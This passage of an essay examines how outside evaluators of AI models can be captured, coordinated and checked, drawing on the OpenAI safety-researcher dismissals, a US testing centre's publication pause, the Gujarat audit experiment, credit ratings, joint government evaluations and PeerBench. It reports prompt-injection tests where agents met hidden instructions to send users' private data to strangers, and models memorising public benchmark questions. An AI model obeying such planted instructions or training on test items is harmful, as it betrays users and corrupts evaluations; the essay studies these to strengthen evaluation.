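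Confidentiality can also hide how dependent an evaluator is. METR sorts sensitive information, which can include its funding and its relationships with laboratories, into six levels of confidentiality. It has good reasons to do so, since an evaluator that leaked trade secrets would soon lose its access. But readers then have to rely partly on METR's own disclosures to judge its independence.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

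An outside evaluator also depends on people inside the company to explain records, find documents and say what is missing. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's side of it, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

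OpenAI said an internal investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not publicly explain what each person had done.

The three researchers disputed this. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, in a post described in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang said the company had accused her of opening an executive's email, but that it had given her access for recruiting and she had asked it to remove that access. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The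 researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

Later reporting complicated both accounts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's security staff had asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages on the encrypted messaging app Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR's website lists among its technical staff. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

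Disappearing messages are a problem for a company that has to know what its staff have shared, but they are also consistent with the researchers' claim to have shared nothing improper. Without the messages or OpenAI's detailed findings, outsiders can't tell which side is right.

The dismissals can affect evaluators whichever side is right. An employee who isn't sure which conversations are allowed may answer METR's questions more briefly, or wait for a lawyer, and METR may not know what it missed. The three researchers feared that OpenAI might use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI has not announced either. In October it said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would share more details in the coming weeks.

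Clear rules would help both developers and evaluators. A developer could agree in advance which employees may speak to an evaluator, through which channels and about what, and give the evaluator the right to publish any refusal. The developer could then punish a real leak without making every conversation with an evaluator look suspicious.

### Pressure from politicians

Government institutes don't need customers, but they depend on ministers for their budgets, leaders and permission to publish. Political pressure on them is capture in the strict sense only if it serves the developers. Politicians may deliberately help developers because they want their country's companies to succeed, or they may have other reasons for keeping a result quiet. Either way, the public loses a source that was supposed to be independent.

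The American testing centre shows how this can happen. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented an executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews powerful models and how much the public sees.

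Criticism came from both parties. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials about the reported ban and urged them to let the centre publish its research where possible. He argued that publication helps American developers of models and benchmarks (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, later asked the Commerce Department to explain reports that the White House had ousted two of the centre's leaders and that the centre had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies.

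One of those leaders, Chris Fall, left in July after three months in the job. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department confirmed his resignation, but that doesn't establish whether he was forced out. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Outsiders therefore couldn't read the terms under which companies had agreed to government testing.

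By November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its officials had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), although the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department.

These reports are good evidence that politicians can control what a government evaluator publishes. They are not evidence that anyone changed a test result. Some findings about dangerous abilities should stay secret, and a new government programme may need time to set its rules. But if the White House released only the reassuring results, that would be selective disclosure, however good the tests were.

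Britain's AISI is also part of a government, yet it published an embarrassing account of its own failures, so government ownership doesn't always prevent candour. It would help if a rule, set before the results come in, required AISI or its American counterpart to publish at least a short statement on every model it tests.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best causal evidence about captured auditors comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test the effect of changing this arrangement.

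The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system for two years. The other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

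The researchers arranged similar checks on the ordinary audits, so they could compare both groups' reports with independent measurements. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, ordinary auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many false readings were just below the limit. This is very hard to explain as honest error, because a faulty instrument should sometimes have made a clean plant look dirty.

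Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. In response, the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. Audit firms that worked in both groups reported more truthfully under the new system, which suggests that the rules changed auditors' behaviour and didn't just replace dishonest firms with honest ones.

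The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and repeated measurements together, so it can't establish how much each contributed to the improvement. Paying auditors from a central fund might have done little if nobody had checked their work. Checks might have been enough without the central fund if auditors believed the regulator would act on them.

Applying the 80 percent figure to AI would also be a mistake, because the experiment is partly about fraud. Many of the Gujarat auditors reported plainly false numbers, whereas METR and AISI publish long reports under their own names and would suffer badly if someone caught them inventing results. The more useful finding is that a legal duty to hire an outside auditor did not produce truthful reports when the plant chose and paid the auditor.

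### Who pays for credit ratings

Credit rating agencies are a closer match for AI evaluators in some ways, because they sell expert judgements and depend on their reputations. They assess how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but since the 1970s the companies that issue the debt have usually paid.

The credit rating agencies' best-known failure came before the financial crisis of 2008. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. That figure alone doesn't prove capture, because many people with no stake in the ratings also failed to foresee the collapse in house prices.

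*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) provides better evidence. It compares Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings of the same bonds before and after Standard & Poor's switched from charging investors to charging issuers in 1974. Moody's had made the same change a few years earlier. Before Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings were lower than those of Moody's. After the switch, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

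The increase was concentrated in bonds that promised higher fees or had lower credit quality, where the agency had the most to gain from pleasing the issuer. The payment systems weren't assigned at random, so something else might have changed around 1974. But a general change in the economy should have affected both agencies, so it wouldn't easily explain why one caught up with the other.

Rating agencies often argued that their reputations would keep them honest. Arena and other AI evaluators can make the same argument, and it has some merit. But reputation works best at keeping evaluators honest when mistakes come to light quickly and people can tell who made them. A bond can take years to default, and a model that an evaluator wrongly calls safe may cause no visible harm before its successor replaces it.

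### The new audit rules

The United States is moving from voluntary evaluation of AI to regular audits. In July 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. A voluntary federal arrangement will start sooner. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The arrangement implements the AI accord that companies signed with President Trump in September.

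Under the accord, the companies hire the auditors. If they also pay them and can replace them, the arrangement resembles the ordinary system in Gujarat. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. A company could therefore choose its auditor before anyone knows exactly which standards the auditor will have to apply.

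Illinois requires its annual audits to be independent, but an auditor that reports a serious fault in 2028 may lose the 2029 contract if the developer is free to choose someone else. An auditor in that position can meet every formal test of independence and still have a strong reason to be lenient. The state will need rules that limit when developers can switch auditors, or at least require them to explain a switch publicly.

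Financial auditing offers some precedents. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen failed to expose Enron's false accounts, Congress restricted the consulting that auditors can sell to their audit clients and created a separate board to inspect auditors' work. Companies still pay their auditors, but the board funds itself through a compulsory fee, so no company can punish it by withdrawing money. AI auditors currently have no such inspector.

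Some of the most detailed proposals come from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing but does not plan to conduct audits itself. Its founder, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines an audit as the rigorous checking of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. It sets out four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

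These levels would help with the problem METR faced when it had to take Anthropic's answers on trust, because a reader who knows an audit's level can tell how much of its conclusion depends on the developer's honesty. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial ties and developers to consider ways of paying them that reduce dependence. But a high level of access doesn't remove the problem of who chooses the auditor. An auditor who sees every document may still interpret close cases generously if it has a valuable contract.

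In a version of the Gujarat system for AI, a public body could approve a list of qualified auditors and assign one to each developer. Developers would pay into a common fund in proportion to their size, and the fund would pay the auditors a fixed fee. A second evaluator would repeat some of each auditor's tests, chosen at random after the auditor has submitted its report.

Repeating a fairly small number of tests can catch a lot of distortion. Suppose an auditor runs 50 tests and reports five of them too favourably. A second evaluator who repeats ten of them, chosen at random, has a 69 percent chance of including at least one of the five. The auditor doesn't know in advance which tests will be repeated, so distorting even a few results becomes risky.

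This works for results that someone can measure again, such as whether a model can find a certain security flaw. It works less well for a conclusion such as "the remaining risk is low", because honest experts can disagree about that. Somebody would also have to keep the model version and test conditions available until the second evaluator had finished.

Random assignment is also harder for AI, because few organisations can currently test a frontier model thoroughly, whereas Gujarat had enough audit firms to choose from. Developers will also object to giving trade secrets to an auditor they didn't choose. The public body could partly address this by checking the auditors' security beforehand. Even with only three suitable auditors, random assignment would stop a developer from picking the one it expected to be most lenient.

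A public body could also be captured. The American testing centre shows why it might be unwise to let a single political office choose auditors, pay them and decide what they publish. A legislature could instead set the fee and publication rules in law, and require auditors to be chosen by a lottery that anyone can watch.

### Does having many evaluators prevent capture?

Ten evaluators are harder to influence than one, and a single honest evaluator can expose the others. This is a good argument for using several evaluators if they work independently and can all publish, but it fails if the developer can hire the most lenient one or release only the report it likes best.

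Suppose each of five evaluators has a 20 percent chance of wrongly giving a model a favourable report, and their mistakes are independent. If the developer can commission all five reports and choose which one to publish, it has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one wrongly favourable report. If all five evaluators must publish and readers follow the majority, the chance of a wrongly favourable verdict is only about 6 percent. The evaluators are equally accurate in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from who controls publication.

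Credit ratings provide some evidence that competition among evaluators can make their evaluations worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the growth of Fitch in a market dominated by Moody's and Standard & Poor's. Where Fitch had a larger share, the other two agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted default less well. An issuer with more agencies to choose from may have more power over each of them. The study wasn't randomised, though, and Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that were changing for other reasons.

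Even evaluators that never compete for money may all depend on the same developer for access. If METR, AISI and Apollo Research each need early access to the next OpenAI model, each has a reason to avoid a dispute with OpenAI. Their caution would then be a shared error, which adding more evaluators doesn't remove. Having different funders would help only partly, because OpenAI would still control access.

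Evaluators that need only the public version of a model are much harder to exclude. A university team can buy access like any other customer, and Arena's voters or a red-teaming crowd can find faults that an invited auditor chose not to emphasise. But without the developer's cooperation they can't test a model before release or inspect what it does inside the company. That work requires an evaluator with privileged access, so the rules for choosing, paying and checking that evaluator matter more here than the number of other evaluators.

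## Coordination: turning many evaluations into one usable answer

Two evaluators' results are easy to compare if both ran the same test in the same way, but then the second evaluator will mostly miss the same problems as the first. If they use different methods, they will probably find more problems between them, but readers won't know how to interpret a score of 73 from one and 83 from the other.

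Evaluators coordinate by agreeing on enough of their work that readers can compare or combine the results. They can agree on an entire test, on the scoring alone, or only on what to record about each run. The less they agree on in advance, the more independent they remain, but the more work it takes to combine their results.

### The case for a common yardstick

Results are hard to compare when everybody tests in their own way, especially for AI agents. An agent's score depends on both the model and its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and organises its work. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a Princeton University project, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) looked at earlier results on nine agent benchmarks. Only two of the benchmarks had results for at least four of the models they were interested in, all tested with the same scaffold. On the other seven, a reader could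 hardly tell whether a higher score came from a better model or a better scaffold.

They then built a shared harness, a program that runs benchmarks and records the results, and used it for 21,730 runs of nine models. This cost about $40,000. Setting up a single benchmark could previously take one person a week, and evaluators who use the harness can skip most of that work.

A common test also gives developers a clear target. If ten regulators each define "helping with fraud" differently, a developer can't easily tell what it has to fix. Some tests are also dangerous in themselves, such as questions about making a biological weapon. These are easier to guard in one place than in ten, though a single theft would then expose the whole test.

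The biggest problem is that a mistake in a shared test affects everyone who relies on it. Kapoor and colleagues spent a significant amount of money running a customer-service benchmark with a ready-made scaffold before they discovered that data leakage in the scaffold had invalidated the results. They then dropped it. If every evaluator had been using that scaffold, comparing their scores might not have revealed the fault, because it would have affected them all.

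It may also be impossible to choose a common set-up that is fair to every model. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, compared two scaffolds on a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of research papers. Switching scaffolds substantially raised the accuracy of one version of Claude Opus and lowered that of another. Whichever scaffold an organiser picked as the standard, one of the two models would have scored lower than it could have.

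### The case for several tests

Evaluators who know a language or a kind of work can notice things that a central team would miss. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government institutes tested two AI agents in nine languages. Some tasks contained hidden malicious instructions, such as an order to send the user's private data to a stranger. Canada's institute, which reviewed the Farsi results, found that the agents resisted these instructions better in Farsi than in English.

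The reviewers saw many more failed attempts to use tools in Farsi, and concluded that the agents probably seemed safer only because they were worse at carrying out the malicious instructions. They expect the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves. An English-only test would have missed this, and a central evaluator with only the pass rates might have concluded that the agents were safer in Farsi.

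Local tests can be cheap. For AI4Math, a group of Latin American students wrote 105 university-level maths problems in Spanish, with worked solutions, and tested six models on them. Prizes and computing cost about $2,040, not counting salaries. In 2025 the organisers were working on a larger version.

Having several tests also protects against the failure of any one of them, and makes it harder to train a model for the test.

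The best reply is that many small tests may add up to a lot of noise. On a test of 105 problems, a score of 70 percent has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Seah and colleagues gave each model 156 tasks per language, so three tasks could move a score by two points. Translation errors also broke some of the tools the agents needed. One well-funded test, with native speakers working on every language, could be both local and precise. A developer faced with fifty obscure tests may also ignore the ones nobody reads, or advertise the three on which its model did best.

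I don't think either case wins outright, and it helps to look at exactly where evaluators' scores come apart.

### Where different scores come from

In autumn 2024 the American, British and Singaporean safety institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model, on the same public benchmarks. On a set of school maths problems, the model scored 89.9 percent in Singapore's test, 94.8 in Britain's and 96.4 in the United States'. All three institutes had first shown the model eight worked examples, and Singapore and the United States had even used the same eight.

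The institutes then shared their code and read the model's answers together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), to which all three belong, traced the gap to how the software extracted the model's final answer and how much text it let the model write while reasoning. After the fix, Singapore's score was 96.2.

On a reading test, the model scored 73.3 when Britain tested it, 77.5 when Singapore did and 82.7 when the United States did, and this time nobody had made a mistake. Britain and Singapore both used basic instructions, but Britain gave no examples and Singapore gave four. The United States had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. Several things differed at once, so the results don't show how much each one mattered.

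These two gaps should be handled differently. The average of the three original maths scores is 93.7 percent, which is lower than any of the correct scores because a bug distorted it. The reading scores are all correct, but they describe different situations. Britain's 73.3 is closer to what somebody would get from a plain request, while the American 82.7 is closer to what the model can do when somebody works at it. A company choosing a model for its staff may care more about the lower score, while an evaluator looking for a dangerous ability needs the higher one. Both would be better served by all three scores, with a line about how each institute got its own, than by an average.

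The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), has since turned this into a rule. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) tells evaluators to always judge outputs with the same scoring criteria and graders. Prompts and settings may vary, depending on what the evaluator wants to learn. If the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best, giving them all the same prompt can be unfair to a model that responds badly to it.

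This is a sensible compromise, and it settles part of the argument over whether to use one yardstick or several. But it makes comparisons depend on how much effort each evaluator puts in. If one evaluator spends a month finding the best prompts for model A and another spends an afternoon on model B, the results won't be comparable even if the scoring is identical. NAAIMES wants evaluators to document every change they make to a prompt and its effect on the results, which would at least let readers see the difference in effort.

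Gaps can be much larger than those in the pilot. Batzner and colleagues cite an older model, LLaMA 65B, with reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the knowledge test MMLU, a difference that came from the harness. They also reran some published evaluations and compared the results answer by answer. On one benchmark, the official run and their own used different test examples, although both followed the same recipe. On another, the official records contained empty answers from one family of models, all scored as zero, while the same models gave real (though mostly wrong) answers in the new run.

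Still, not every difference matters. In another part of the joint exercise, the British, European and Australian institutes gave two openly released models a series of hacking puzzles and changed one setting at a time. Removing one tool or rewording the instructions had no significant effect. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), helped it solve almost no additional puzzles. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, hurt one model's performance but not the other's.

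These were fairly weak models, and a stronger one might have made good use of the extra tokens. Seah and colleagues therefore recommend trying different settings on a few tasks before running the whole test. That seems a better use of time than negotiating a standard value for every setting.

The puzzles themselves caused more trouble. On one of the two benchmarks, 40 percent of one model's failed attempts and 13 percent of the other's showed signs of technical faults, such as missing files. One puzzle gave the wrong file name, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Having more evaluators run the same benchmark would not have fixed the name unless somebody had read the transcripts.

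### Joint testing by governments

The network behind these exercises began in November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Britain became its coordinator when the network took its new name, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

A second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, followed the pilot and examined whether results change with the language of the test. According to Korea AISI, its lessons were that grading is subjective, translation is imperfect and automatic scoring has limits. The third exercise, on agents, was the largest so far.

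Joint tests vary widely in how independent the evaluators are. In the fraud and data-leakage part of the third exercise, Singapore ran the main tests, and the other institutes translated the tasks and judged the agents' behaviour in their own languages. That part therefore had mostly one evaluator with many expert judges, and a fault in Singapore's software could have affected all nine languages. In the pilot, by contrast, three separate runs had exposed that kind of fault.

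The human judges were very useful, though. They disagreed with one LLM judge on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and with another on 23 to 41 percent. The LLM judges were usually more lenient than the people, but in Mandarin Chinese both were stricter, which an institute that had checked its LLM judge only in English would have missed.

The network's members met in Seoul in July 2026, where they completed their first guidance document and planned to work next on testing agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers only automated tests, mostly of what models can do. It leaves out agents, red teaming and tests of how a model tends to behave, which matter most for many safety decisions.

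The network also doesn't yet publish verdicts on current products. It calls the agents "Model A" and "Model B" in its third report because the aim was to improve methods. This anonymity probably makes cooperation easier, but nobody can use the report to choose a model. The network's members are governments with their own interests. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, wrote in February that its testing centre would keep advocating for US interests in the network's discussions.

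### Writing one test together

A consortium can combine many points of view before testing begins. MLCommons, whose members include AI companies and academic researchers, wrote the AILuminate benchmark this way. AILuminate tests chatbots with many hazardous requests, on subjects such as violent crime and suicide. Its first full version gave each system one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. The network's second exercise used AILuminate as one of its tests.

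A grade like this is very easy to use, and no single author decided what counts as harmful. But everyone relies on the same test, including whatever the consortium overlooked when designing it. Capture is also a worry again, because some of the consortium's members make the systems that the benchmark grades.

The AI Evaluator Forum works on the conditions for testing instead. Its standard, AEF-1, covers evaluators' independence and their access to models. Two evaluators could both meet such a standard and use completely different tests. If they then disagreed, readers would have less reason to suspect that one had depended too much on the developer or had seen too little of the model, but they couldn't use the standard to tell which evaluator was right.

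### Sharing records instead of tests

Evaluators can also keep their own methods and agree only on how to record them. Every Eval Ever, launched in February 2026 by the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, is a common format and public collection for evaluation results. Each record lists who ran the test, whether they were the model's developer or an outsider, which model they tested, how they accessed it, the settings they used, and what the score means. By May 2026 the collection held more than 200,000 results on 22,235 models. Researchers can reuse these results instead of repeating the runs, which Batzner and colleagues estimate would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

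The collection keeps conflicting results. It includes both scores for LLaMA 65B as valid records and notes the different harnesses used. Nobody can quietly edit an accepted record, and contributors fix mistakes through open corrections and retractions. Evaluators who disagree therefore don't have to settle on one number before they publish.

Most records leave out what a reader would need to explain a disagreement. In 98 percent of the results, the service that ran the model is missing or marked as unknown. The temperature setting is present in only 23 percent of records, averaged across the 31 formats the results came from. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* explains that the format deliberately allows blanks so that incomplete results aren't lost. If every record had to name the service that ran the model, about 2 percent of the results would be left.

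A volunteer collection also reflects its contributors' interests. Excluding human baselines, five companies made 23 of its 24 most frequently evaluated systems. A less popular model used by a hospital in Kenya may have hardly any results, however good the format is.

Hugging Face launched a related service, Community Evals, in the same month. The owner of a benchmark publishes instructions for running it, anyone can submit a score, and the score appears on the model's page with a label showing whether the developer or someone else supplied it. *How Hugging Face Community Evals Are Replacing Black-Box Leaderboards* (Wondrasek, 2026), a blog post for a software company, says that the site keeps a history of who submitted what, but that a model's owner can close submissions or hide results. If so, the service still needs a safeguard against selective disclosure.

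The two projects now work together. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to send a score from the collection to the model's page, with a link back to the full record. Most visitors probably want no more detail than that, and anyone who doubts the score can follow the link.

### Two say "safe" and one says "unsafe"

None of these arrangements gives readers a way to decide what to do when evaluators reach opposite conclusions. For example, three evaluators might test whether a new AI agent will help its users commit fraud, and two might report that it is safe while the third reports that it is unsafe.

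The meaning of the disagreement depends on why there were three evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives three reasons for using outside assessors: to confirm a developer's results, to add an independent method, and to supply expertise that the developer lacks. If all three evaluators repeated the same test, one of them has probably made a mistake or been unlucky. If only the third knew how fraud works in Nairobi, all three reports may be accurate, because the other two didn't test for that kind of fraud.

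The simplest way to decide is by majority vote, under which the agent would count as safe, but this is risky. Suppose one agent in five is dangerous. Each evaluator recognises a dangerous agent half the time, wrongly flags a harmless one 5 percent of the time, and makes mistakes independently of the others. After two reports of "safe" and one of "unsafe", the probability that the agent is dangerous is 41 percent, about twice what it was before testing. The single "unsafe" outweighs the other two reports because these evaluators often miss a danger but rarely flag a harmless agent. The probability is higher still if the two evaluators who reported "safe" tend to miss the same dangers.

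Under these assumptions, majority rule would approve half of all dangerous agents. It would block fewer than 1 percent of harmless ones.

A veto, under which one "unsafe" blocks the agent, would approve only 12.5 percent of the dangerous agents. But it would also block 14 percent of the harmless ones, and that share would rise as evaluators are added, reaching 40 percent with ten. A developer would then have a good reason to resist every additional evaluator, when a safety rule should encourage developers to accept more of them.

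The third option is to find out why the evaluators disagree. With the same numbers, about a quarter of all agents would get a split verdict and need investigating, so this is practical only if each investigation is fairly quick.

The investigators should first check that everybody tested the same version of the model. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies replace the model behind an online service without changing its name, so two evaluators who tested a week apart may have tested different models. One evaluator may also have tested a version without the usual safeguards.

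Next, they should compare what each evaluator meant by "unsafe". In the joint exercise, some agents began to carry out a malicious request and then stopped to ask a question. The human judges called this a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some LLM judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished. Two evaluators that used LLM judges could outvote one that used human judges, even though all three had seen the same behaviour.

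Conversely, an evaluator who reported only the overall pass rate could make a clumsy agent look dangerous. For some harmless but ambiguous tasks, the exercise counted an agent as failing if it couldn't get its tools to work.

If the disagreement remains, the third evaluator should give the other two the exact inputs and the full record of what the agent did. They can judge that record without being told the original verdict, then try to reproduce the failure. A few unsuccessful attempts don't refute a clear record of the first failure, because the failure may be rare. If the agent helps with the fraud in one run out of 50, two evaluators who each try ten times have a 67 percent chance of never seeing it. They would need about 150 runs in total to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

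Sharing the inputs can be risky when they would help a criminal. Canada's institute argues for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but would withhold material like dangerous datasets and successful ways around a model's safeguards. Evaluators could exchange such material privately and publish only whether the others confirmed the failure.

I would not use a veto for a ranking. Almost every agent fails at least once if enough people attack it, as Gray Swan's contest showed, so a veto would put nearly all of them in last place. A ranking should show how often and how badly each agent fails, with the same scoring for all. Majority rule is tolerable for individual judgements here, because a mistake may drop an agent a place or two and the organiser can correct it the next month. If the evaluators' overall scores still differ, the ranking should show the range and leave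 agents with close scores tied.

A decision to release a model is different, because some harm can't be undone by a correction. A confirmed failure should block release if it is serious enough, however many evaluators missed it. "Confirmed" means that someone other than the developer and the evaluator who found the failure has checked the record and agrees that the agent did what the report describes. This removes most false alarms without letting a majority overrule a real failure. What counts as serious should be settled before testing starts. An agent that moves money out of a stolen account should not be released in that state, but one that writes a slightly misleading advertisement probably can be.

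The rule also has to cover cases where the investigation isn't finished by the planned release date. Releasing the agent by default rewards the developer for answering questions slowly, while blocking it by default means one careless evaluator can delay a harmless product for months. A reasonable compromise is to release the agent without the abilities involved in the disputed failure. If the third evaluator's evidence concerns bank transfers, for example, the agent could be released without access to payments.

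## Verifiability: checking a result without trusting the evaluator

The records that would confirm an agent's failure are seldom public, so most readers can't check such a finding themselves.

A result is verifiable if an outsider can check it without trusting the evaluator. Transparency is how much the evaluator discloses, and an evaluator can disclose its whole method without making the result verifiable. AISI has described how it tested GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network, but outsiders can't repeat the test because they can't get a version of the model without cyber safeguards. A result can also be verifiable when the method is secret. If a developer claims that its model has found a way to crash a certain program, anyone with the program can try it.

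Outsiders can check some of a company's claims about its AI models but not others. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its R1 model had scored 79.8 percent on a maths competition, against 79.2 percent for OpenAI's o1. A month earlier it had put the cost of training V3, the model on which it built R1, at less than $6 million. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, blame these unverified claims for a panic that took $589 billion off Nvidia's market value in a day. Anyone with enough computing power could rerun the maths test, because DeepSeek had released R1 and the competition problems were public, but this helps only if people check the score before they act on it. Outsiders had no comparable way to check the training cost.

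### Open questions and secret questions

Publishing a benchmark's questions lets anyone look for mistakes in them, as FutureHouse did with Humanity's Last Exam, but it also lets any developer train on them. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a small test in which GPT-4 solved all ten easy programming problems published before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. If GPT-4 had been equally good at both sets, its ten successes would all have been on the old problems by chance only about once in 185,000 tries. The recent problems may have been somewhat harder, but memorisation seems a more likely explanation.

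Secret questions are harder to train on, but readers have to trust the evaluator that the questions are good. Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. The content includes the questions and answer key, while the design means the quality the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so.

The College Board keeps current questions on the SAT, an American university entrance test, secret, but it publishes what the test covers and how well scores predict university grades. A university has its own students' scores and grades, so it can check the prediction without seeing the questions. An AI evaluator with a secret chemistry exam could similarly publish the models' scores and let laboratories check whether the models that did well are more useful to chemists.

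The American standards agency NIST tests face recognition software on private images. Companies send NIST their software, so the images don't have to leave the agency. To test a closed language model, evaluators usually have to send their questions to the company that runs it.

Truong and colleagues are less clear about scoring. They count the formula that combines the scores as content, which they say should be private, but elsewhere they list scoring methods among the things to publish. Keeping the formula secret gives developers a reason to work on both maths and coding, because they don't know how much each will count. But an evaluator could also change a secret formula after seeing the results.

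No single disclosure lets an outsider check everything:

| What the evaluator publishes | What an outsider can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answer key | Whether the questions are clear and the answers right | Whether developers have trained on them |
| The intended quality and validity studies | Whether the evidence supports this reading of the score | Whether the secret questions fit the description |
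| Scoring or ranking code | Whether the calculation follows the stated rules | Whether the evaluator ran this code on all the data |
| Every answer, judgement or vote | Whether the scores follow from the data | Whether the judgements were honest and competent |
| Exact model version and settings | Whether a rerun gives a similar score | Everything, if the developer has withdrawn that version |
| All versions tested, with scores | Whether the developer announced only its best result | Whether it ran other tests privately |

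Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its votes. Anyone can run the code on the public votes and check that it does what Arena says, but they can't confirm that the full set of votes gives the leader 1526 points. Truong and colleagues overstate Arena's openness when they credit it with releasing all its prompts, answers and votes, since it leaves out private battles, among other things.

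A sample of votes can expose only large errors. If Arena published a random twentieth of its votes, an outsider's margins of error would be about 4.5 times as wide as Arena's. The leader's margin would grow from 10 points either way to about 45, which is more than its lead of about 40 points over the model in 20th place. The outsider would also have to trust Arena to have chosen the sample fairly.

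Arena has good reasons not to publish every conversation. People type private things into chatbots, and developers would train on the text. But the ranking calculation needs only the names of the two models, the result and a few counts, such as the length of each answer. If Arena published those for every vote it counted, anyone could recalculate the scores without reading the prompts. They would still have to trust Arena's decisions about which votes to discard. The data would also help people plan vote rigging, so delaying publication by a few weeks might be sensible.

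### How PeerBench works

In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) propose keeping questions secret for a limited time. Their platform, PeerBench, borrows from supervised exams, and they intend it to complement open benchmarks.

Contributors register with a credential such as a university email address. Each writes a test and a program to score the answers. The platform records a cryptographic fingerprint of both, a short string that would no longer match if the contributor later changed either one. A central server then runs the test on every registered model, and the contributor stores the answers and calculates the scores.

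The server assigns the test to at least three reviewers at random. They see a small random part of it, in a form that is hard to copy, and check that the scores match the records. Each reviewer grades the test's quality from −1 to 2, and reviewers with better reputations count for more in the average. If *q* is that average and *r* the contributor's reputation, the test's weight in the models' scores is

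0.7*q* + 0.3 × (*r*/100, up to a maximum of 2)

or zero if the result is negative.

The platform keeps a fixed number of live tests. Whenever a new one arrives, the server retires an old one, choosing tests with zero weight first and then the oldest. It publishes the retired test with all the answers, scores and reviews, and never uses it again. Readers therefore have to trust a score until the tests behind it are retired, when they can check it.

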